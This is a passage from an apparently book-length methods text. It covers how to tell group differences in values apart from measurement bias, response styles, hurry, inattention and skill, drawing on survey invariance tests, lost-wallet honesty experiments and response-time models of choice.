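| Metric | The loadings are also equal | How the trait varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts are also equal | The groups' average levels of the trait |

With metric invariance, a researcher can ask whether the attitude changes more with age in Germany than in the United States, because comparing older and younger people within a country cancels that country's intercept. Saying that Germans are more welcoming than Americans on average requires scalar invariance, since the two countries' intercepts no longer cancel. A further level, strict invariance, also requires equal error variances, but few researchers test for it because comparing averages does not depend on it.

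A claim that one group values helping more than another is a claim about averages, so it needs scalar invariance.

### The test and what it misses

The most common test is *multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis*. Software first estimates loadings and intercepts separately for each group. It then refits the model with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, and a third time with the intercepts forced to be equal too. Each restriction makes the model fit the data worse, and the researcher has to judge whether the loss is large enough to matter.

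Suppose the survey about helping strangers has three questions, all with a loading of 1. The first group averages 3.0 on each, and the second averages 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0. If the second group cared less, all three of its averages should be lower. Only one is, so a model with equal intercepts fits badly, and the researcher learns that the first question works differently in the two groups.

But if the second group averaged 2.5 on all three questions, a model with equal intercepts would fit perfectly, and the researcher would conclude that the group cared half a unit less. The group would produce the same averages if its members cared just as much but were equally modest in answering all three questions. The test can only detect a bias that affects some questions more than others.

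Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found what looks like a real case. The European Social Survey normally sends interviewers to ask people how much they trust others and their country's institutions. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 participating countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries, then recovered when the interviewers returned, while countries that had kept their interviewers saw no such drop. People probably claim more trust when an interviewer is listening, so the two sets of countries were not comparable in that round. Yet in a test of 23 countries, they seemed more alike in that round than in the rounds before and after it. The test flagged only 6.9 percent of the loadings and intercepts for trust in other people, compared with 7.6 percent in the round before and 11.4 percent in the round after.

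The criteria for passing also have weaknesses. The traditional one is a chi-square test of whether chance could explain the loss of fit. With tens of thousands of respondents, even a trivial difference in intercepts is statistically significant, so larger studies are more likely to fail. Most researchers therefore use a fit index such as the CFI, which equals 1 for a perfect fit, and accept a restriction that lowers it by no more than about 0.01. That cutoff is a convention, and the index measures the fit of the whole model. Someone comparing two groups wants to know how far the differing intercepts have shifted the gap between their averages, which the index doesn't show.

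### When the intercepts differ

A researcher whose data fail the scalar test can look for *partial invariance*. If at least two questions have equal loadings and intercepts in every group, the researcher can compare the groups using those questions and let the others differ. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient, while a detailed simulation in 2019 found that it works under various conditions. The method depends heavily on picking the right questions. Allison faced a similar choice when he had to assume that some factor affected men's and women's promotions equally.

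The *alignment method* makes the choice automatically. It searches for group averages that leave most questions working alike and a few working very differently. For the group that averaged 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0, it would select equal traits and one odd question over a trait gap of 0.17 with all three questions somewhat off. This is sensible if most questions are sound. But if the second group really did care half a unit less, and two of the three questions failed to show it, the method would treat the only accurate question as the odd one. Its inventors first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differ, and later allowed more.

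A related approach allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups. It works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When a difference is large or systematic, the method pulls it toward the average and distorts the estimates for questions that were working properly.

Researchers can also collect new data using *anchoring vignettes*. After rating themselves, people rate a few described characters, such as Maria, who carries a stranger's shopping home once a month. If the first group gives Maria 4.0 and the second gives her 3.5, the second group rates half a point more strictly. Correcting for this would remove the whole gap between the groups' self-ratings of 3.0 and 2.5. The correction assumes that people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves and that both groups picture the same Maria. The first assumption would fail for people who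 are modest about themselves but generous about others, as the second group might well be.

### Value surveys in 49 cultural groups

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory of personal values, along with a questionnaire that avoids the word "values". Each item describes a person by what matters to them, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to themselves. The latest version has 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions.

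Almost all the values passed the configural and metric tests. Schwartz and Cieciuch had not expected scalar invariance, which researchers rarely find with so many groups, and they warn that comparisons of averages can be biased without it. An earlier, shorter version in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven values, and these also reached metric but not scalar invariance, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

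So the questionnaire can show, for example, whether people who prize tradition are older than those who don't, and whether this holds equally in Peru and Poland, but it cannot by itself show that Peruvians prize tradition more than Poles do. Schwartz and Cieciuch add that metric invariance lets researchers compare which values rank highest in each culture. That claim is harder to justify from the equation, because a group's ranking depends on its average answers and therefore on its intercepts. If modesty lowers one group's answers about helping by half a point, helping will fall in that group's ranking.

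Intercepts often differ because of *response styles*, habits of using a rating scale that have little to do with the question. Some people agree with nearly everything, which raises all their answers. Others prefer the ends of the scale, which exaggerates differences. A common remedy is to subtract each person's average answer from each of their answers, as *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* did with a German version of Schwartz's questionnaire. If Anna's answers average 5 and Ben's average 4, and both rate helping 5, helping scores 0 for Anna and +1 for Ben.

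The subtraction removes the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything, but it also removes any real difference in how much Anna and Ben care about things in general. It leaves most of any bias that affects only one topic, such as modesty about kindness.

### Whether researchers should insist on invariance

If researchers could compare averages only when they had scalar invariance, they would have to give up most comparisons of countries. The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks they have already discarded far too many useful measures for this reason. In a reply published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), he complains that researchers dismiss measures for lacking "internal coherence" even when they relate to other things as theory predicts. On this view, if countries that score high on a tolerance questionnaire also have fairer laws and less violence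 against minorities, the questionnaire probably measures tolerance.

Other critics agree at least in part. Bratt quotes Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke, who hold that a statistical test cannot replace the difficult work of showing that a measure means the same thing everywhere. David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner object to the prohibitive tone of the debate. They fear that researchers who take the trouble to collect data abroad will fare worse than those who collect it only on their own campus.

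Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that much of the failure comes from the arithmetic of scales with a top and a bottom. Where nearly everyone gives religion the highest possible score, the answers hardly vary, so questions about religion hardly correlate and their loadings differ from those elsewhere. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert support this with a mathematical proof and an example in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). People in such a country may understand every question perfectly, but the averages may still be hard to compare, because two countries that both score 4.9 out of 5 could differ a good deal in ways the scale can't show.

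Checking whether a measure has the expected relationships with other variables is reasonable when there are forty countries. It helps little with two groups, because a single gap between them will match any other difference between them. Even with forty countries, the check can mislead if the bias varies across countries in the same way as the trait. If people in richer countries are both more tolerant and more eager to seem tolerant, wealth will predict the answers whether the questionnaire measures tolerance or eagerness to seem tolerant.

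*The Mismeasure of Culture* makes a different criticism. It traces the demand for invariance to concerns about fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals, and argues that the assumptions behind it are usually irrelevant when comparing societies. A test that underrates members of one group can keep an applicant from getting a job, while a slightly biased national average harms nobody so directly. But a value learner that applies a group's average to individual members is judging individuals, as an employer does, so the concern about fairness applies to it.

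Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, defend the test and say that several of Welzel's main arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One disagreement is about what a value score is. In a *reflective* measure, the trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a *formative* measure, the answers add up to the total, as glasses of beer and wine add up to a person's drinking, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Welzel treats values as formative, which makes a test based on correlations largely irrelevant. Meuleman and colleagues reply that he offers too little theory to support this.

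For a value learner, the reflective view is the only useful one. A total of onions shared and dishes washed describes what a player did. It is a reason to expect a donation afterward only if something in the player, such as concern for others, produced those acts and will also produce donations.

Welzel and his co-authors also argue that averaging over a whole country removes most measurement error. Averaging does remove most random error, but it leaves intercepts unchanged because everyone in the group shares them. The half point in the example above would remain even if everyone in the group were surveyed.

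Bratt examined how much this matters in practice, using the trust questions from eleven rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Scalar invariance failed. Bratt then compared each country's plain average with a score corrected by the alignment method. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.994 or higher for trust in other people and 0.983 or higher for trust in institutions. A plain average was therefore good enough for ranking countries that differ widely in trust.

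That result is less reassuring when the gap between two particular groups is small. As Bratt points out, a correlation of 0.98 across many countries still allows large errors for one or two of them. When Bratt followed trust in institutions within Belgium over time, where changes are usually smaller, plain averages and corrected scores correlated at only 0.786. The margins of error for the plain averages were also too narrow. The corrected scores did not protect against the missing interviewers either, because the alignment method did not detect them.

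### Lost wallets in forty countries

Measuring behavior avoids the need for people to interpret a rating scale, but the same act may not measure the same value in each group. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) measured honesty by whether people reported lost wallets. Research assistants handed transparent wallets to employees at banks, theaters, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities. They said they had found the wallet on the street and were in a hurry, then left. Each of the 17,303 wallets held a grocery list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. The researchers also put a key in most of them and money in some, usually the equivalent of $13.45. They then counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

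On average, employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries, which neither the public nor a sample of leading economists had predicted. The countries' overall rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent, and national income explained only part of the variation.

The two results depend on different levels of invariance. The effect of money comes from comparing wallets within the same country. Employees had the same email habits whether or not the wallet held money, so those habits cannot explain why money raised the rate. Ranking the countries by honesty requires that equally honest people everywhere be equally likely to send an email. Cohn and colleagues' own model of the decision includes the effort of contacting the owner, alongside concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief. That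 effort is a situational constraint, and it is greater for employees who seldom use email. In a country with many such employees, the extra effort would lower the intercept and make the country look less honest.

China had the lowest email rate, at 7 percent for wallets without money. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Controversies Over Civic Honesty Measurement*, repeated the experiment there and also recorded whether they could get the wallets back. The email rate was about as low as before, but they recovered roughly 78 percent of the wallets. They concluded that many people in China had acted honestly by keeping the wallet safe for its owner.

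This shows that employees who didn't email the owner often hadn't stolen the wallet. It doesn't show how China compares with other countries, because nobody knows how many employees elsewhere also kept the wallet safe without emailing. Comparing recovery in China with emails in Switzerland would mean comparing two different acts. A recovered wallet is also weaker evidence of concern for the owner than an email, since an employee who forgets a wallet in a drawer has kept it safe too.

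Yang and colleagues attributed the pattern to collectivism. They found that more collectivist countries had lower email rates, and that wallets in more collectivist parts of China were more likely to be recovered. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn say in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”* that the second finding was a mistake. The measure of collectivism was the share of each province's farmland planted with rice, and the regression also had a separate term for every city except one. Every wallet in a city has the same rice figure, so the city terms already account for everything that rice could explain. To estimate a coefficient for rice, the software has to drop another city's term, and the coefficient then reflects only the difference between the two cities without terms.

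Changing which city the researchers left out at the start should therefore make no difference, but it changed the coefficient from 0.456 to −1.989. Without the city terms, the coefficient was 0.097 and not statistically significant. Tannenbaum and his colleagues ran 4,400 versions of the analysis, and collectivism was significant in none of them. With only ten cities, the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship, so the claim is unsupported, not disproved. The finding about countries does not depend on this error, but we can't tell from it whether collectivists are less honest, prefer to keep things safe, or live where fewer people use email.

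Tannenbaum and his colleagues also defended emailing as a sign of honesty. In Yang's data, 88 percent of the wallets whose finders had emailed came back with everything in them, compared with 64 percent of the others. This is good evidence that emailing is related to honesty within China (in the equation, that its loading is not zero), but it is not evidence about the intercept.

Suppose half the employees in each of two countries are scrupulous and half are careless. In the first country, 80 percent of the scrupulous and 40 percent of the careless send an email. In the second, where people rarely use email, 30 percent of the scrupulous and 10 percent of the careless do. Sending an email is a sign of scruples in both countries. The overall rates are 60 and 20 percent, although the countries are equally scrupulous.

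Measuring full return instead creates a similar problem when comparing wallets with and without money. A wallet that never held money can't come back with money missing, so wallets with money have one more way to come back incomplete. Tannenbaum and his colleagues simulated the experiment using the rates of loss in Yang's data, with finders who treated both kinds of wallet alike. At those rates, about 74 percent of the wallets without money would come back complete, but only 66 percent of those with money. An analyst would find a statistically significant difference 41 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. Yang and colleagues' finding that wallets with money were less likely to come back complete may therefore not be evidence about honesty.

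### Calling instead of emailing

In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tried a means of contact that people there use every day, the messaging app WeChat. They first asked people how likely they would be to put various contact details on their belongings. On a scale from 1 to 7, WeChat averaged 5.1 and email 3.6. They then handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, each containing a key but no money. A sticker on each wallet had a code that opened a WeChat page, where the finder could press a button to call the owner. The finders called about 59 percent of the time.

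The gap between this result and 7 percent is large, but Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly. They used two cities instead of eight and a different mix of institutions, and some of their stickers carried messages meant to encourage reporting. They also had no wallets with an email address, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from WeChat. Their study does show that email is an unusual way to return a lost item in China, so the country's last place in the original ranking is a poor measure of its honesty.

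Their data also show how much the rate for the same people and wallets depends on which act the researchers count. Finders scanned the code on 66 percent of the wallets, called about 59 percent of the time, and wrote a message only 11 percent of the time. Most of those who wrote had already tried to call, so writing was largely a fallback.

Suspicion may also have mattered. In an online experiment, people in China were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet held no money. A sticker assuring finders that the wallet was safe to report lowered the share who called to 47 percent, from 63 percent with a sticker that lacked the assurance. Hung and colleagues think the assurance reminded people of a danger they might otherwise have ignored. If fear of scams differs between countries, it will shift their intercepts too, even if every wallet carries the locally preferred means of contact. Hung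 and colleagues did not measure suspicion outside China, so the size of its effect on the ranking is unknown.

### How many acts a value learner needs

A value learner that observes only one kind of act is like a survey with one question. In the cooking-game study, that act was leaving an onion on the bridge. A difference of 0.10 onions per soup between groups could come entirely from a difference in the trait or entirely from a difference in intercepts.

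No analysis of that act alone can decide between them, because there are too few observations. Suppose there are two groups, and the investigator already knows the loadings and assumes equal intercepts. For each act, she observes two averages, one from each group. She has to estimate one intercept per act, plus the difference between the groups in the trait. The data can contradict her assumption only if she has more averages than quantities to estimate, and with one act she has two of each.

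| Acts measured | Averages observed | Quantities to estimate | Left over for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

One act can't test the assumption of equal intercepts, because the assumption fits any two averages perfectly. Two acts can give conflicting results, for example if one group leaves fewer onions for the other chef but washes just as many of the other chef's dishes. The investigator then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the onions overstate the difference in values or the dishes understate it. A third act can match the result of one of the first two, which is useful if most of the acts are sound.

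In practice she also has to estimate the loadings, from how strongly the acts go together among the members of each group. Three acts give her three variances and three covariances. Once she has fixed the scale of the trait, these are just enough to estimate three loadings and three error variances, so she can't test whether a single trait lies behind all three acts. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* had this problem with Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three descriptions for each value, so the configural model for each value fits by definition. Bratt avoided the problem by analyzing two kinds of trust together. With four acts there are ten variances and covariances and only eight quantities to estimate, which leaves two degrees of freedom for a test. A value learner therefore needs at least three acts to compare loadings and intercepts between groups, and at least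 four to also check that one trait explains them.

Extra rounds of the same game don't count as separate acts, because an unfamiliar keyboard would lower a player's sharing in every round. The same people must also perform all the acts, or the investigator can't see which acts are correlated.

The acts should also depend on different constraints. Leaving onions, washing dishes and fetching bowls all take speed, so a group of slower players might do less of each. The test would then wrongly indicate a difference in caring, much as it failed to detect the missing interviewers. An untimed choice between rounds, such as whether to give the other chef some of your points, would not depend on speed. If the slower group gave away just as many points, the investigator would have reason to doubt the other three acts as measures of caring, even though their results were consistent.

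Finally, the list of acts should include each group's usual way of expressing the value, and the investigator should record every act on the list in every group. Researchers repeating the wallet experiment could put an email address, a phone number and a code for a popular local app on every card in every country. Someone who phones has no need to email as well, so using any of the three would count as contacting the owner. The researchers would then return to every counter, including those that had made contact, and record whether the wallet was still there and whether anything was missing.

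## Separating values from attention and time pressure

Two groups may understand a task alike and express the same value through the same acts, yet one may help less because its members are in a hurry. Timing their choices may reveal this difference, which counts alone would not show. People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, and slowly when the two appeal to them about equally. People in a hurry also decide quickly, but less consistently. An observer who knows both how often a group's members help and how long they take to decide can therefore rule out some explanations that fit the counts alone.

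### A model of choices and decision times

Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe such decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a player deciding whether to share an onion keeps a running tally that starts at zero. Reasons to share push the tally up, reasons to keep push it down, and random noise moves it in either direction. Its average rate of increase, $v$, is higher the more the player values sharing over keeping. The player decides when the tally reaches one of two boundaries, sharing the onion at $a$ and keeping it at $-a$. Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, so their boundaries are closer to zero.

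With the noise set to 1, the chance of sharing and the mean decision time are

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}\qquad\qquad \text{mean time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where tanh is a standard function that climbs from 0 toward 1 as $av$ grows. The first formula is the earlier choice rule with no default, a value difference of $v$ and an attention multiplier of $2a$. Halving $a$ therefore changes the choices exactly as halving $v$ does. It has a very different effect on the times.

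| Group | $a$ | $v$ | Shares | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Cares less | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |

If one unit of time is five seconds, the hurried group decides in a little over one second, and the group that cares less takes almost five seconds.

An analyst who doesn't know $a$ and $v$ can work them out from the last two columns. The analyst scores each shared onion as +1 and each kept onion as −1, then divides the average score by the mean time to get $v/a$. This ratio is important in many models of decision making, according to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025). The log odds of sharing equal $2av$, so multiplying them by $v/a$ and halving gives $v^2$. The hurried group has an average score of 0.24, a ratio of 1 and log odds of 0.5, so $v^2$ is 0.25 and $v$ is 0.5.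 For the group that cares less, the ratio is 0.25 and $v$ is 0.25.

Many methods simplify by assuming that everyone has the same boundary. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn the average preference of people who label chatbot answers when their tastes differ and each anonymous person may contribute only one choice. It proves that choices and response times together are enough if all the labelers share one boundary, even an unknown one. The paper estimates that boundary from the fastest choices, which depend on it much more than on what people want.

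The shortcut is risky when comparing groups. Suppose an analyst assumes that the hurried group has the baseline group's boundary of 1. The hurried group's ratio of 1 then implies a $v$ of 1, twice the baseline group's, so the hurried players seem to care twice as much about sharing. If the analyst had looked only at their choices, they would have seemed to care half as much. Both groups in fact care equally, which the analyst would have found by estimating a boundary for each group.

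Defaults also affect response times. In the drift-diffusion model, a habit of sharing can act as a head start, so that the tally begins above zero, closer to the upper boundary, where the player shares. A player with this head start shares faster than she keeps, on average. Without it, if she faced the same choice repeatedly, sharing and keeping would take her equally long on average.

Distraction is harder to separate from values. A player who is half watching television takes in the reasons for sharing more slowly, which lowers $v$ just as caring less would. If distraction halves $v$, the player shares 62 percent of the time and takes 0.98 units of time to decide, like someone in the last row of the table. To tell distraction from indifference, an investigator needs some choices where she already knows how much the options differ.

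### Sensitivity to a known difference

Xing analyzed a data set of this kind, in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, each time choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the size of every difference was known. Some participants responded to these differences far more strongly than others. The slope, meaning the increase in the log odds of choosing the better bar for each step of difference, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. With a difference of one step, a participant with the lowest slope would choose the better bar about 61 percent of the time, and one with the highest slope about 94 percent.

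If the difference had been unknown, a value learner that used the same attention multiplier for everyone would have estimated that the difference mattered six times as much to one participant as to another. An investigator cannot tell from the slope whether attention, eyesight or effort produced it, but can correct for it without knowing.

On average, participants took 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing measured the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much better it was, which is still so little that an investigator would need many trials.

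Participants also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. One extra second of looking was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing that bar, almost as large as the increase for one step of real difference. Looking may have influenced the choice, or participants may have looked longer at a bar they were already about to choose.

Someone may judge the bars carefully but pay no attention to the other chef, so a better control task for a kitchen game would use the game's own screen and ask players, for example, whether the other chef's pot is full. If one group answers less accurately, or takes longer to reach the same accuracy, its members are probably noticing less of what happens in the other kitchen.

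Xing also measured how far people's votes on chatbot answers depart from what any single set of scores would predict. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds, weighted by votes, unexplained. In simulations where scores explained everything but chance, the unexplained share averaged 2.5 percent and reached 4.2 percent less than 1 percent of the time.

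The misfit is real but small, and differences in taste among the voters may have caused it, rather than uneven attention. It also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the misfit was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

### Learning a group's preference without a formula for the noise

The drift-diffusion formulas assume a particular kind of noise. In a group, differences in people's tastes also look like noise, and they may not fit that assumption. Suppose 60 out of 100 players slightly prefer to keep an onion and 40 strongly prefer to share it. Most players keep it, but the average preference may favor sharing. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how response times can reveal the average preference without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

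The test is to count how many people have chosen each option by each moment. If one option is never behind, the group on average likes it at least as much as the other. In both of these examples, 60 players keep and 40 share.

| Time | First example: kept | First example: shared | Second example: kept | Second example: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 seconds | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| After 4 seconds | 45 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
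| When all have chosen | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If keeping also leads at every moment between these, the first example reveals a preference for keeping. The second doesn't reveal a preference either way, because sharing led early and keeping led at the end. This inference relies on quick players having strong preferences. If keepers are ahead at every moment, then for any strength of preference, at least as many players prefer keeping that strongly as prefer sharing that strongly, so the average preference must favor keeping.

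The proof requires that a stronger preference always means a faster answer. The relation between strength and speed must be the same for everyone, though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the test usually still works when speed also varies for reasons unrelated to preference. Strength of preference must also be comparable between people. Where these conditions hold, the test finds the correct preference in data from the standard economic models, which treat errors in both directions alike. It also works for drift-diffusion models whose boundaries move closer together over time.

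In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extended the approach to determine which of two groups prefers an option more strongly. Their method needs only one choice from each person. They validated it on questions with an uncontroversial answer, such as which of two lines is longer, and then surveyed a representative sample in Britain on inequality, gender discrimination and environmental policy. On almost 40 percent of the questions, the answers alone showed a significant difference between groups that the new method contradicted. They suspect that people gave the socially acceptable answer in several of these cases. For example, some women who oppose gender quotas may feel obliged to support them in a survey.

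The contradictions could also arise if one group answers everything quickly because its members are busy, since the method counts fast answers as strong opinions. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani did not adjust their own data for general differences in speed, because they wanted to test the method in its simplest form. But they advise researchers to adjust when comparing groups that differ in age or in other ways that affect speed. One way is to divide each person's response time by their time on a control question.

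### Whether hurry makes people generous

Besides making choices less consistent, time pressure might favor one kind of choice. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that it favors generosity. In their main experiment, groups of four played a public goods game in which each player received 40 units of money and the experimenters doubled the common pot. Players who decided faster gave more. In later experiments with time limits, players who had to decide quickly gave more than players who had to wait. The researchers concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they take time to calculate.

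Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object to inferring that a choice is intuitive because it is fast. People decide fast when a choice is easy, so generous choices will be fast in any game where most people find generosity easy. To test this, the researchers had 175 people play three versions of the game that differed only in how much each group member received for every unit in the pot.

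| Each member receives per unit | Average given | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5, as in the original game | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half of players gave less than the slower half when giving cost them 70 percent of each unit, but more when it cost only 10 percent. In the middle version, the difference was not statistically significant. If generosity were the intuitive response, the faster half should have given more in all three versions. In a separate experiment, 25 people repeatedly chose between a selfish and a generous division of money, and they made selfish choices faster. Once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person preferred one division to the other, they found no difference in speed.

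They point out that their results do not address the experiments with time limits. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) retested one of those experiments by combining 21 new runs, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Players under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than players who had to wait. In the original data, they had given 8.6 points more.

The original analysis excluded everyone who missed the time limit and found a difference of 15.3 points. When the replicators did the same, they found a difference of 10.4 points. But this excluded 66 percent of the players under time pressure and only 7.5 percent of those told to wait. Suppose a third of all players decide quickly and give 60 percent of their money, the rest decide slowly and give 45 percent, and a time limit doesn't affect how much anyone gives. The average is 50 percent in both conditions. If the researchers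 keep only the players who followed the timing instructions, the time-pressure condition contains only quick deciders, who give 60 percent, while the other condition keeps almost everyone and still averages about 50 percent. The researchers would then find a gap of about 10 points that the time limit didn't cause.

Most people in the replication missed the time limit, so it was a weak test of time pressure and cannot rule out a small effect on those who met the limit. But it does give good reason to doubt that time pressure generally makes people more cooperative. Time pressure can affect other kinds of choice. In *Voting under time pressure*, a laboratory experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), a time limit made people more likely to vote for the option they preferred most, instead of voting tactically, under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins.

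Hurry can make a group share more often even without any generous impulse. Like low attention in the earlier onion example, it moves choices toward an even split between sharing and keeping, so a hurried group shares more often when most people prefer to keep what they have.

This suggests a check that doesn't require timing people's decisions. The investigator can run one version of a game where helping takes a small sacrifice and most people help, and another where it takes a large sacrifice and few do. If two groups differ only in how rushed they are, the more rushed group should help less in the first version and more in the second. A group that cares less about other people should help less in both.

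### Options people never noticed

A player who never saw the other chef's request did not decide against helping. Economists call the options a person considers the person's *consideration set*. Someone can miss a good option because it was far down a list or because they were looking elsewhere.

Suppose a café sells lentil soup, which 90 percent of customers notice, and fish stew, which only 50 percent notice because it is around the corner. Everyone who notices the stew prefers it. So 50 percent buy stew, 45 percent buy soup, and 5 percent notice neither and leave. A value learner would infer that customers like the two dishes about equally.

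Removing one dish at a time shows that this is wrong. Without the soup, stew sales stay at 50 percent, because everyone who had noticed the stew was already buying it. Without the stew, soup sales rise to 90 percent. If customers had seen both dishes and liked them about equally, removing either would have increased sales of the other. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti showed in 2014 that researchers can identify people's preferences when chance determines which options they consider. The café example works only if removing one dish does not make the other easier to see.

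Price changes can also show how many customers notice a rival's prices. Suppose two insurers sell the same home insurance at the same price, and all the customers in a town are with the first. If customers compared prices, about as many would switch after a $50 increase by their own insurer as after a $50 cut by the rival, since the difference in price is the same. If 20 percent switch after the increase and 4 percent after the cut, most customers probably never saw the rival's price. The increase appeared on their own bill, which gave them a reason to compare. If it led everyone to compare, and the customers who saw the rival's cut were as willing to switch as the rest, then about one in five saw the cut (4 percent divided by 20 percent).

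The effect of moving an option is usually easier to interpret than the effect of changing its price, because moving it can make people notice it without making it a better deal. In a helping game, the investigator might move the request for help to the middle of the screen. Suppose two groups each share 40 percent of the time. In the first, half the players notice the request and 80 percent of those share. In the second, 80 percent notice and half of those share. If the players who miss the request are otherwise like the rest, making it impossible to miss would raise sharing to 80 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second. This would reveal a large difference in willingness to help that could not be seen in the original sharing rates. But a prominent request may also suggest that the designers want players to help, so the investigator should ask players afterward how they interpreted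 its placement.

Response times alone can be misleading. A player who never saw the request may put the onion in the pot without pausing, and an analyst who treats speed as a sign of strong preference will conclude that the player strongly opposed sharing. An eye tracker would show whether the player had looked at the request.

Treating missed details as random mistakes is also risky. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who compares two videos of a robot and overlooks a barely visible ball. They trained simulated robots on comparisons from artificial teachers whose errors depended on what was in the clips. In most settings, a leading method for filtering out random errors did worse than methods with no filter. A similar problem could arise if one group regularly overlooks a detail that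 another sees, because the errors would follow a pattern that a value learner could mistake for a preference.

### Recording times and checking them

Response times are easy to record. Survey software typically records them, and even experiments not designed to study them often have usable time stamps. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard data sets for teaching language models people's preferences still omit response times. The clock should start when the player can first see the choice and stop when the player acts. In a game where players are always moving, the investigator needs a clear starting event, such as the moment a request appears.

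She should then randomly assign members of each group to a short or a generous time limit and to a faint or a prominent request, which gives four conditions per group. To avoid the problem in the time-pressure experiments, she should choose a limit that nearly everyone can meet and include everyone in the analysis, even those who miss it. She can then estimate $a$ and $v$ separately for each group and condition, as well as how often each group notices the request.

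The random time limits also test the model. If hurry only makes people settle for less evidence, the shorter limit should lower $a$ and leave $v$ unchanged. If $v$ also falls, players may have stopped looking at the other kitchen, and the investigator cannot treat a difference in $v$ between a hurried and an unhurried group as a difference in values. If decisions take just as long when one option is obviously better as when the two are close, the times are probably measuring something other than the difficulty of the choice.

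Long response times often reflect a slow phone or slow reading. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that the time people need to read information may follow different rules from the time they need to decide. If the hurried group in the first table played on old phones that added 0.74 units to every response, its mean time would rise from 0.24 to 0.98. Its average time and choices would then no longer distinguish it from the group that cares less.

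A delay caused by a slow device or slow reading postpones even the fastest answers, while caring less hardly changes them. But caution also postpones the fastest answers, so the investigator should measure the delay directly. She can ask everyone to tap a square as soon as it appears on their own device, and subtract the time this takes. To measure reading time, she can show a text of the same length followed by a question with an obvious answer. If she has only the original recordings, she can repeat the analysis with a range of plausible delays. If the conclusion changes when she assumes one group's phones are half a second slower, it is too weak to support a claim about values.

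## Separating values from skill and effort

A player may have plenty of time, look straight at the other chef, and still misjudge whether the chef needs an onion. Another may judge correctly and then press the wrong keys. Neither mistake is evidence about how much the player cares. An investigator therefore has to distinguish skill (what a person can detect or do) from the threshold at which the person chooses to act.

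### Spotting need and being willing to help

Suppose volunteers at two railway stations offer to carry travelers' suitcases, and a researcher later asks every traveler whether they had wanted help. Volunteers at North station offered help to 84 percent of the travelers who wanted it and 16 percent of those who didn't. At South station, the figures were 69 and 31 percent. Someone who looked only at the travelers who wanted help would conclude that the South volunteers were less willing to help.

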